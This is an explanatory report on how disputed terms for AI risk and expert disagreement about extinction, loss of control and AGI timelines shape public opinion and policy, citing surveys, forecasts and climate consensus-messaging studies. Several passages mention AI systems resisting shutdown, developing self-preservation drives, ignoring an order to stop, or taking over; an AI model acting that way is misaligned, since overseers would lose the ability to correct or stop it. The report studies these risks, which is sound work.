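# How disputed language and expert disagreement about AI risk affect public opinion and policy

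## Which words for AI risk are disputed, and why?

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how dangerous it is and what to call the danger. The best-known attempt at common wording is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the non-profit Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023. It holds that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won computing's Turing Award for their work on neural networks, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

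A signer accepts only that AI might cause human extinction and that preventing this deserves effort on the scale of work against pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence contains no probability, date or policy, so people who put the chance at one in a hundred and people who put it at one in two can both sign. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, kept the text to 22 words so that experts with different fears and different remedies could sign together. He thought a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted it. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had initiated the statement. He said he wanted it because researchers had for years treated extinction as taboo and feared for their careers if they raised it.

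The statement ranks priorities, but the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), published the same day, ranks dangers: "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". These claims differ because a person can want high priority for a fairly small risk when so few people work on it. The release also calls it crucial to address the harms AI already causes, which the statement does not mention.

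Two months earlier, another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), had made a much more specific request. Its letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The concerns in the letter range from propaganda and the automation of jobs to "loss of control of our civilization", and its notes cite Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru's critique of large language models in the same list as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Few people from the leading laboratories signed the letter, Roose noted, but many signed the one-sentence statement in May.

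In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) went further with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. They want it to stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will proceed safely and under control, and "strong public buy-in". The statement sets no end date and does not specify how much agreement counts as consensus or how to measure buy-in. Signers interpret it differently: one wrote in Asia Times that it was an unequivocal call for a global ban, while Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Russell's remark appears in FLI's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, which FLI's site now dates to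 March 2026.

### Extinction, catastrophe and loss of control

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the idea's place in AI research to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that any superintelligence built with current methods would be uncontrollable and kill everyone. People use the term to set apart outcomes from which there is no recovery.

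Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims with thin support, machines described as if they were people, and a habit of exaggerating the stakes. They argue that the futures these papers describe can be neither proved nor disproved, and that attention to them comes at the expense of harms regulators could tackle now. However, their sample is skewed towards what they criticise, because they searched for phrases such as "human extinction" and "rogue ai", which favour dramatic writing. They also searched only two databases of indexed journals. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that much of the newest safety research appears as preprints and blog posts.

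A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths, that need not end humanity. Companies seem more comfortable describing risks at this level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review that Bengio chairs, has a table of twelve developers' policies for their most advanced models. Anthropic grades its systems by "catastrophic" risk, OpenAI writes of "severe harm", and Amazon of "significant harm to the public". The word "existential" does not appear in the table. Milder terms can still draw criticism. Bareis and colleagues class SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, as alarmist existential-risk thinking, although the phrase they quote from it concerns "catastrophic harms".

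Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Legislators in Europe and the United States have adopted the phrase, but Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, found that it has no agreed meaning. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a safety-engineering paper, compares two official definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Under the definition in the 2025 edition of the international safety report, loss of control occurs only when AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". A model that its operators could not shut down for a day would arguably meet the European definition but not the report's.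 A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still, since on a literal reading it covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions.

Stix and colleagues propose keeping the phrase "loss of control" but dividing it into grades. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm but are easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people can still contain at a cost, and "strict" loss of control covers permanent and maximally severe cases, such as extinction. They fear that without grades, officials will raise alarms over minor failures and the public will come to see the whole idea as speculative. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) raises a more basic objection, finding that writers on the subject often don't define control at all. It also separates people losing control from machines gaining it, which takeover stories merge, because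 disruption alone could cause people to lose control without any machine gaining it.

### Safety, ethics and security

Writers disagree about how much the term "AI safety" should cover. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) distinguishes three usages. The broad usage includes any research aimed at reducing harm from AI, including research on biased algorithms and breaches of privacy. A narrower one limits the field only or mainly to catastrophes from future systems. The third treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in aircraft or power stations and estimates how likely they are. This usage would exclude Bostrom's theoretical arguments and proposals to license large models.

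Harding and Kirk-Giannini show that researchers often state the broad definition but work with the narrow one. Wikipedia's article, in the version they quote, likewise defines the field by "accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences" and then singles out existential risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad usage for a practical reason. How a field is defined affects who gets funding and whom politicians invite as experts, so a definition that leaves out discrimination also leaves out the people who study it. They concede that the broad definition has limits, because questions about who may legitimately hold power over AI, or what justice its victims are owed, are not chiefly about reducing harm.

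Many who work on those questions prefer the name AI ethics. Their field concentrates on fairness, accountability and transparency in systems already in use, and therefore on present harms, which are those AI already causes, such as discrimination or job loss. Roytburg and Miller describe each side's objection to the other. Ethics researchers argue that concern with unlikely future disasters draws money, talent and attention away from people AI is hurting today. Safety researchers with an engineering outlook reply that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are hard to turn into changes to a model or its training.

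AI security has a clearer textbook meaning. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) assigns unintended failures to safety and deliberate attacks to security, and criticizes technical and policy communities for using the two terms interchangeably. The distinction is hard to maintain because the most feared misuse, such as a terrorist getting a chatbot's help with a weapon, involves both a person with hostile intent and a product that should have refused. The international safety report counts malicious use as a safety matter. Governments have their own reasons for preferring "security", and some have renamed institutions accordingly.

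### AGI, superintelligence and p(doom)

Three more terms describe how capable AI might become and how likely people think disaster is. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds human performance at a wide variety of tasks, which is roughly how Roose explained it to newspaper readers. Companies use the term for their goal, and some safety researchers use it for the systems that worry them. Bareis and colleagues dislike this literature's recurring comparison of AI with humans because they think it presents people and machines as rivals and reduces both to how well they score.

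Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually everything, but since September 2026 US federal agencies have written "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind. FLI has not kept to one threshold either. The note above its 2025 statement defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while its press release requires only "most" of them. The difference would matter a good deal in a law prohibiting superintelligence. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who signed the statement, took companies' talk of superintelligence to mean products that imitate humans, prey on children and sell advertising. He was using a term for future AI to complain about present harms.

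P(doom), from the notation for a probability, is informal shorthand for a person's own estimate of the chance that AI leads to extinction or a comparable disaster. It is popular among AI researchers and technology executives because it sums up an outlook in one number. But two people who both answer "10%" may have different disasters and different decades in mind. Bareis and colleagues raise a deeper objection that applies here. Analysts normally quantify a risk by multiplying the size of a loss by its probability, but they have no record from which to work out the probability of an event without precedent.

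### How the vocabularies grew apart

According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI safety and AI ethics both took shape as organised fields from the mid-2010s, when AI systems were coming into practical use. Safety drew its questions from philosophy about the far future and from technical work on systems that pursue the wrong objective. It had strong support from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Ethics grew out of the social study of technology and research on discrimination. As a result, when an AI system causes harm, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified goal, while ethics researchers tend to look for an old injustice that the system has learned to repeat.

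By 2023, the words people used for AI risk signaled which camp they belonged to. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay from that year by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, describes three camps. "Doomsayers" spoke of safety and extinction. "Reformers" spoke of ethics or integrity and pointed to racist policing software and badly paid data workers in Kenya. "Warriors" spoke of national security and competition with China, some sincerely and some, Schneier and Sanders suspected, for the money. The essay is a useful record of how the argument sounded, but it isn't neutral, since Schneier and Sanders say outright that they agree with the reformers. Its categories are also rough, since it puts Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among the warriors a few months after he signed the CAIS statement on extinction.

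Later counts of research papers partly support the idea of separate vocabularies. Roytburg and Miller gathered 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, sorted them using lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and found that about 83% of collaborations were between authors from the same camp. But by the same method, just over half of the authors with two or more papers had a mixed record, which suggests that the two communities are not fully separate. Because the study used keywords to assign camps, it measures shared language at least as much as shared belief.

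Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety. They found "injustice" and "recourse" (a person's means of challenging an automated decision) almost only in ethics papers, and "catastrophic" and "backdoor attacks" only in safety papers. About 95% of the papers did not engage in any depth with the other field. Much of that is ordinary specialisation, because a paper on making image recognition robust has little reason to discuss labour rights. But the two fields often worked on the same problem under different names. Both worry that nobody can see why a model produces its answers. Ethics researchers mostly ask for explanations that an affected person could act on, while safety researchers study "mechanistic interpretability", the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's internal computations. Both also try to work out whose values a system should follow and how to make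 it follow them.

### Three kinds of dispute

Disputes over these words tend to mix questions that call for different evidence. Some of these questions are about meaning, such as whether "loss of control" includes a failure that engineers repair within a week, or whether research on biased hiring software counts as AI safety. Experiments cannot settle such questions, but people can by agreeing on a definition.

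Other disputes are about whether a word fits the facts. Two researchers may define existential risk identically and still disagree over whether AI poses one. Some ethics papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection reject talk of lost control because, they argue, it credits deployed systems with abilities that those systems often lack. Tests of newer systems can overturn that claim, so it may now be out of date even if it was fair at the time.

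The remaining disputes are about how words affect audiences. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on a web forum, CAIS hoped to move extinction "further into the overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice in public without being dismissed. Schneier and Sanders feared that apocalyptic talk would "smother the momentum" for practical rules. Both are predictions about audiences, so only evidence about audiences can test them. Neither prediction depends on the facts about AI, so a scientist may take extinction seriously and still avoid the word in front of a legislature.

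Researchers who study audiences look for framing effects, which are changes in opinion caused by how the same facts are presented. For example, an experimenter could randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same account of an AI system that ignored an order to stop, with the heading "safety failure" for one group and "loss of control" for the other. If the groups then differ in how much regulation they want by more than chance would produce, the heading caused the difference. Comparing a text about extinction with one about job losses is a looser test, because the texts differ in information as well as wording.

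Writers on all sides freely allege polarisation, which means that a gap between groups' opinions widens over time. If 60% of one party's voters and 40% of another's want stricter rules on AI, the parties disagree, but they have polarised only if the gap later grows, for example to 70% and 30%. Bareis and colleagues call the public controversy over uncontrollable AI "polarized", and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers who ignore one another could harden political camps. Both teams studied academic papers, so neither measured whether any such gap among the public has grown.

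## How much do experts really disagree, and how much is about words?

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers offers a test for whether an argument is only about words. Both sides restate their positions without the disputed word, and if no part of the original disagreement survives, the dispute was verbal. Chalmers takes an example from William James, in which a man circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People argue over whether the man went round the squirrel. If they can't say "went round", they have to describe where he walked and which side of the squirrel he passed, and they agree on both.

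In arguments about AI, banning the disputed word usually removes only part of the disagreement. The rest may be about facts (what AI will do) or values (which harms deserve money first).

### When AGI will arrive

A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and one who doesn't expect it before 2060 may be defining AGI differently. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) defined it for respondents as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines it as a system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of useful desk tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the same write-up instead requires the system to beat top human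 performance on the vast majority of such tasks. A system that designed new drugs but couldn't reliably run a payroll might meet Field's definition but not the institute's.

If the two researchers drop the term "AGI" and put dates on particular abilities, some of the thirty years between their forecasts may disappear, though probably not all. The institute polls a standing panel of experts, and in April and May 2026 its median expert (the one in the middle) saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for when was 2050, with a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and a 25% chance that it happens after 2065. Because that range is so wide, two people who name different years may hardly disagree.

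The wording of a question can also change the dates researchers give. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace, Julia Fabienne Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Their combined answers gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks and the dates should be close. The words "task" and "occupation" may not explain the whole gap, because the questions differed in other ways too. People asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and people asked about occupations first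 thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon. Readers need to know which question researchers answered before taking either date as what researchers think.

### One survey, five headlines

The same survey supplies many of the figures that people quote on extinction. It is now three years old, and expectations were already changing quickly when it was run. Its respondents expected machines to be able to do every task thirteen years sooner than respondents had in 2022. AI Impacts, the group that runs the survey, repeated it in 2024 but has not yet released the results, according to its *FAQ*. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), published in November, reports how 241 language models answered one of the extinction questions and still uses the 2023 answers to represent human researchers.

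Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction, assigned at random, and nearly everyone also answered a more general question about the long-run effects of advanced AI.

| What respondents put a probability on | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
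| The same outcome, caused by AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with human extinction as the example | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

Losing control is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high, and the means differ by about three points, which is more than chance would normally produce in groups this large. Naming a mechanism may have made the disaster easier to picture. Whatever the reason, experts are open to framing effects on the question for which the public most wants their judgement. Grace and colleagues mention a more extreme case from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers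 asked. Estimates were much lower when the question came with the odds of other rare events.

The gap between the median and the mean has a simpler cause. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 77%. The median is 5%, because the fifth and sixth answers are both 5%. The mean is 16%, and the two most worried people account for nearly three-quarters of it. Without them, the mean would be about 5% as well. The real answers had a similar shape, with many low numbers and a long tail of high ones. From the 2023 survey a newspaper could therefore have printed any of these headlines, and all of them would have been true:

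- Typical AI researcher sees 5% chance that AI wipes out or permanently disempowers humanity
- AI researchers put risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 16% on average
- Nearly half of AI researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance that AI ends or disempowers humanity
- Most AI researchers put risk of extinction or disempowerment from AI below 10%
- Two in three AI researchers think advanced AI is more likely to turn out well than badly

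The third and fourth headlines both come from the finding that 47% of those asked the general extinction question answered 10% or more. The last comes from the question about long-run outcomes. It doesn't contradict the others, because nearly half of the people who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones still gave extremely bad ones at least a 5% chance. A fairer but clumsier headline would be that about half of respondents answered 5% or less and almost as many answered 10% or more.

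Writers have not always chosen carefully among these numbers. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* gives 5% as the "mean", about a third of the true mean. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the mean of 14.4% for the next hundred years but leaves out the median. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, asserts a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe. Part of its evidence is that 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. That is a large share, but 62% gave a lower figure, and the question didn't cover whether misalignment would be the cause.

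Critics of the survey suspect that worried researchers were more likely to take part, since only 15% of those invited did. AI Impacts replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that the median was also 5% among people who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that the 5% median wasn't caused by worried researchers responding more often. The estimate may still be inaccurate, because, as Grace and colleagues point out, the respondents are experts in AI and have no known skill at forecasting.

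Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave much lower figures. In a 2022 tournament that Grace and colleagues cite, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. The median was 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why such groups differ. It recruited 22 people for what it called an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. The eleven "concerned" participants were experts recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and by people in the effective altruism movement. The eleven "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two AI experts. For eight weeks they read, made forecasts, and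 argued online and by video call. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

All the participants used "existential catastrophe" to mean human extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. At the start, the median skeptic gave AI a 0.1% chance of causing this by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Even some of that small movement had little to do with the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

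Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so they were not misunderstanding each other either. They also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could keep themselves running and resist being shut down. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

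Because the definition was fixed, a dispute about words can't explain why the groups' final estimates differed by a factor of more than 160. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They also started from different assumptions. Skeptics thought the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

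The choice of outcome and deadline did matter, however. When the organisers asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy within the next thousand years, the skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. So a large part of the disagreement was about how soon disaster would come and how complete it would be. Several skeptics also found their own low numbers alarming, and one wrote that a 1% risk is high. The institute chose this small group because its members disagreed, so we can learn little from the results about how divided experts are in general. But they are good evidence that time and effort alone don't bring the two sides together.

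*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a newer survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, fits the same pattern. In May and June 2026, its panel estimated the chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. Experts gave a much lower median chance, 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, to a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than a tenth of the world's people die within five years. Two experts who answer 2% and 10% might agree about how dangerous rapid progress is and disagree only about whether it will happen.

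Banning the term "existential risk" therefore leaves a real disagreement about facts, but it also exposes some differences over what would count as a loss. The term covers a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and people have different ideas of what those prospects are. In a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a forum post, one survey respondent reported answering around 65% to questions on which they expected respected colleagues to say 10%. The commenter thought that asking whether the future would fall short of its full potential invited high numbers, since people seldom arrange anything perfectly. People may call a comfortable future in which AI makes all the important decisions a catastrophe or a success, and no forecast can settle which it is.

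Individual estimates of p(doom) are even harder to compare, because they can cover different periods and assume different conditions. In the notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman collects three. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving might be less worried about the next ten years than Hubinger is, and Williams might give a much lower figure for a world with regulation.

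### Tools and agents

Field used a survey to try to explain such differences by what researchers believe about the technology and what they have read. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and got 111 responses. About two-thirds of respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. Only 9% were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the survey.

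The answers fell into two clusters. People who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that we can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Field calls this the view of AI as a "controllable tool". The opposite view, of AI as an "uncontrollable agent", holds that advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Researchers don't divide neatly between the two clusters, though. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Since those figures add up to 120%, at least about a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. The two are compatible, because a person can think the strongest warnings are excessive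 and still want engineers to take the problem seriously.

Field also asked how well people knew ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (In the abstract, Field gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" it, which is a different and more dramatic claim.) People who knew the ideas were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else.

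Field concludes that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the evidence is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about its dangers, so worry could lead to familiarity rather than the reverse. And a handful of safety researchers, who knew the terms and were far more worried than anyone else, could account for much of the correlation.

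An experiment within the survey tested the effect of reading more directly. Field randomly assigned respondents to read a passage by Stuart Russell on the danger of misaligned AI, one of two other warnings about technology, or a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Their opinions barely changed, and the differences between passages were not statistically significant. Only 87 people got past this stage, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and a few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for knowing a field. But the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration had far more exposure, a median of 80 hours, and their opinions hardly changed either. Ignorance may therefore explain some researchers' lack of concern, but not that of the best-informed skeptics.

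### Should "AI safety" cover everything?

If two people disagree about whether research on biased hiring software is AI safety, Chalmers's test is to have them restate the dispute without that term. If nothing depends on the label, the dispute disappears. Usually, though, the label affects something, such as who gets particular grants or seats on an advisory committee, and they may still disagree about that.

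Harding and Kirk-Giannini set two requirements for a good definition of AI safety. It should explain why the work that people already call AI safety belongs together, and using it should lead to less harm. They think the broad definition, research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, does better on both counts. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and much of it applies to both mild and severe dangers. For example, a language model can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the text it learned from, so a definition limited to future catastrophes would separate problems that have the same cause.

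Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities to argue that the broad definition reduces harm. The first chooses projects and advisers purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The second does the same but considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only work that uses engineering methods. The restricted communities will miss some good opportunities, so the unrestricted one does best. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that a narrow definition would let companies advertise their commitment to safety while resisting rules on the harms they cause today.

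Catastrophic risks could lose priority in a field that covers everything. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that they would lose only their automatic priority, because a community that follows the evidence will still put work on them first if it prevents the most harm. Real communities may not choose so well. Funders like results they can measure, and it is easier to show that a filter has reduced insults than that a project has made extinction less likely. A government could spend its whole "AI safety" budget on current products and honestly claim to have funded the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also suspect that work on catastrophes will turn out not to deserve priority. Someone who thinks extinction is quite likely will disagree, and changing the definition won't settle that disagreement.

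The 2023 survey included a small test of whether the wider meaning of "AI safety" makes researchers less supportive. Everyone who got the question on funding priorities read a definition of AI safety research with four examples, and half also saw a fifth, about reducing bias in AI models. Adding the fifth example made no significant difference to their answers, and 70% of all respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority. The test was mild because the definition was already broad without the bias example.

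### Forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has revised its forecasts in both directions within a year. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicted that coding would be fully automated about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A mid-2026 update moved the group's dates slightly earlier, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) moved them much earlier. All the November update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the update by its full title, which ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". People who read only that title would not guess that the update's authors give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually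 all tasks before 2028.

Others expect a longer wait. Ege Erdil, a researcher in the debate Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil and the AI Futures Project were forecasting slightly different events, but that doesn't fully explain their disagreement, because Erdil allowed a year longer and still gave a much lower probability.

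Paul Christiano, who helped develop a way to train AI from human feedback, told a Toronto audience that there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). Without a number, it is hard to tell how far Christiano and Erdil differ, because people call a 10% chance high for a plane crash but low for rain. A takeover would also require more than capable AI, since the systems would have to act against people and succeed.

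Much of the disagreement over dates is about whether AI can speed up its own development. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but university researchers were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading companies. Company researchers have better evidence because they see unreleased systems, but they also work among people who share their expectations, and many have money at stake.

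The best-known argument that AI won't soon cause a break with the past is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. Their argument depends on separating steps that forecasts often merge: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, and people and institutions adopt those products and reorganise their work around them. They argue that the later steps take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals and power companies need evidence, training and legal permission before they let AI make decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's abilities from its power to affect the world, which depends on what people let it do. They expect ordinary methods such as audits, access limits and monitoring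 to keep people in control, and they would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure than restrict AI to a few trusted organisations.

Fast progress in mathematics or coding doesn't refute the essay, because its main claim is that AI's abilities change the world slowly. Forecasts from the institute's panel also give this claim some support. Asked how AI would rank by 2040 among the technologies of history, experts on the panel gave a 35% probability to the level of electricity, more than to any other level. But they gave another 35% in total to the two levels above it, which represent changes on the scale of agriculture or the rise of humans.

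Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker for AI research. An AI company can adopt its own tools within days without having to persuade a hospital or regulator, so the delays they describe might not apply until after capabilities had advanced greatly. They would answer that research has bottlenecks too, such as the time experiments take, and that a much more capable system would still need people to give it power. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk, they and members of the AI Futures Project agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until a much stronger system existed, and that such a system would not be normal if it came soon. They still disagreed about whether it would come soon.

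## Does hearing experts disagree change what people believe?

Most experiments on how the public responds to expert agreement concern climate change. Many test the gateway belief model, which the psychologist Sander van der Linden and several co-authors proposed in 2015. According to the model, people who hear a consensus message, a statement of how far experts agree on a claim, raise their estimate of that agreement. Because people tend to trust a view that most experts share, they then become surer of the claim and more worried about it, and so more willing to support public action. Perceived agreement is the "gateway" because the later changes depend on it.

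If the same chain works in reverse, reports that experts disagree about AI would lower perceived agreement, then belief and worry, then support for policy.

### How far a consensus message reaches

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), in *The gateway belief model*, tested the chain from perceived scientific agreement to support for action on 6,301 American adults. Everyone answered questions about global warming at the start and end of a survey, which included unrelated topics to hide its purpose. In between, half read that "97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused global warming is happening", while the other half sorted words. Those who read the message raised their estimate of scientists' agreement by about 17 percentage points, but their support for action rose by only 0.11 on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.03 in the control group.

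Većkalov and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, tested a similar message on a much more varied group of 10,527 people. They report effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If d is 0.47, the average person who saw the message scores higher than about 68% of the people who didn't. If d is 0.05, the figure is 52%, close to the 50% expected if the message had no effect.

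| Outcome | US study, as published | US study, rescaled | 27 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The American effects look larger partly because van der Linden and colleagues divided them by the variation in how much people changed during the survey, which is smaller than the variation in their opinions. The rescaled column divides by the variation in opinions instead, which removes most of the gap between the studies. The remaining difference in perceived agreement makes sense because the Americans had more to learn, with an average starting estimate of 67% compared with 85% in the international sample.

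Both studies found that a consensus message teaches people what scientists think but changes their own opinions much less. It may have no effect on policy support. The American study found a statistically significant effect, but the range of plausible values in the international study, −0.03 to 0.08, includes zero. Većkalov and colleagues conclude that a single message is not enough to change people's policy preferences.

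The model predicts this shrinkage. In the American study's standardised units, the link from the message to perceived agreement had a strength of 0.40, and the link from perceived agreement to support for action, through all routes combined, had a strength of 0.10. Multiplying them gives 0.04 for the whole chain. Worry was the most important intermediate step, with a link to support of 0.20, compared with 0.03 and 0.04 for the two beliefs.

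The order of the steps is less certain than their size. Random assignment shows that the message caused the average changes, but not that people supported more action *because* they had revised their view of scientists. That inference rests on a correlation, since people who changed one answer most also tended to change the others. Someone in an agreeable mood might have raised all of them at once. The international study can't resolve this because it didn't measure every belief beforehand.

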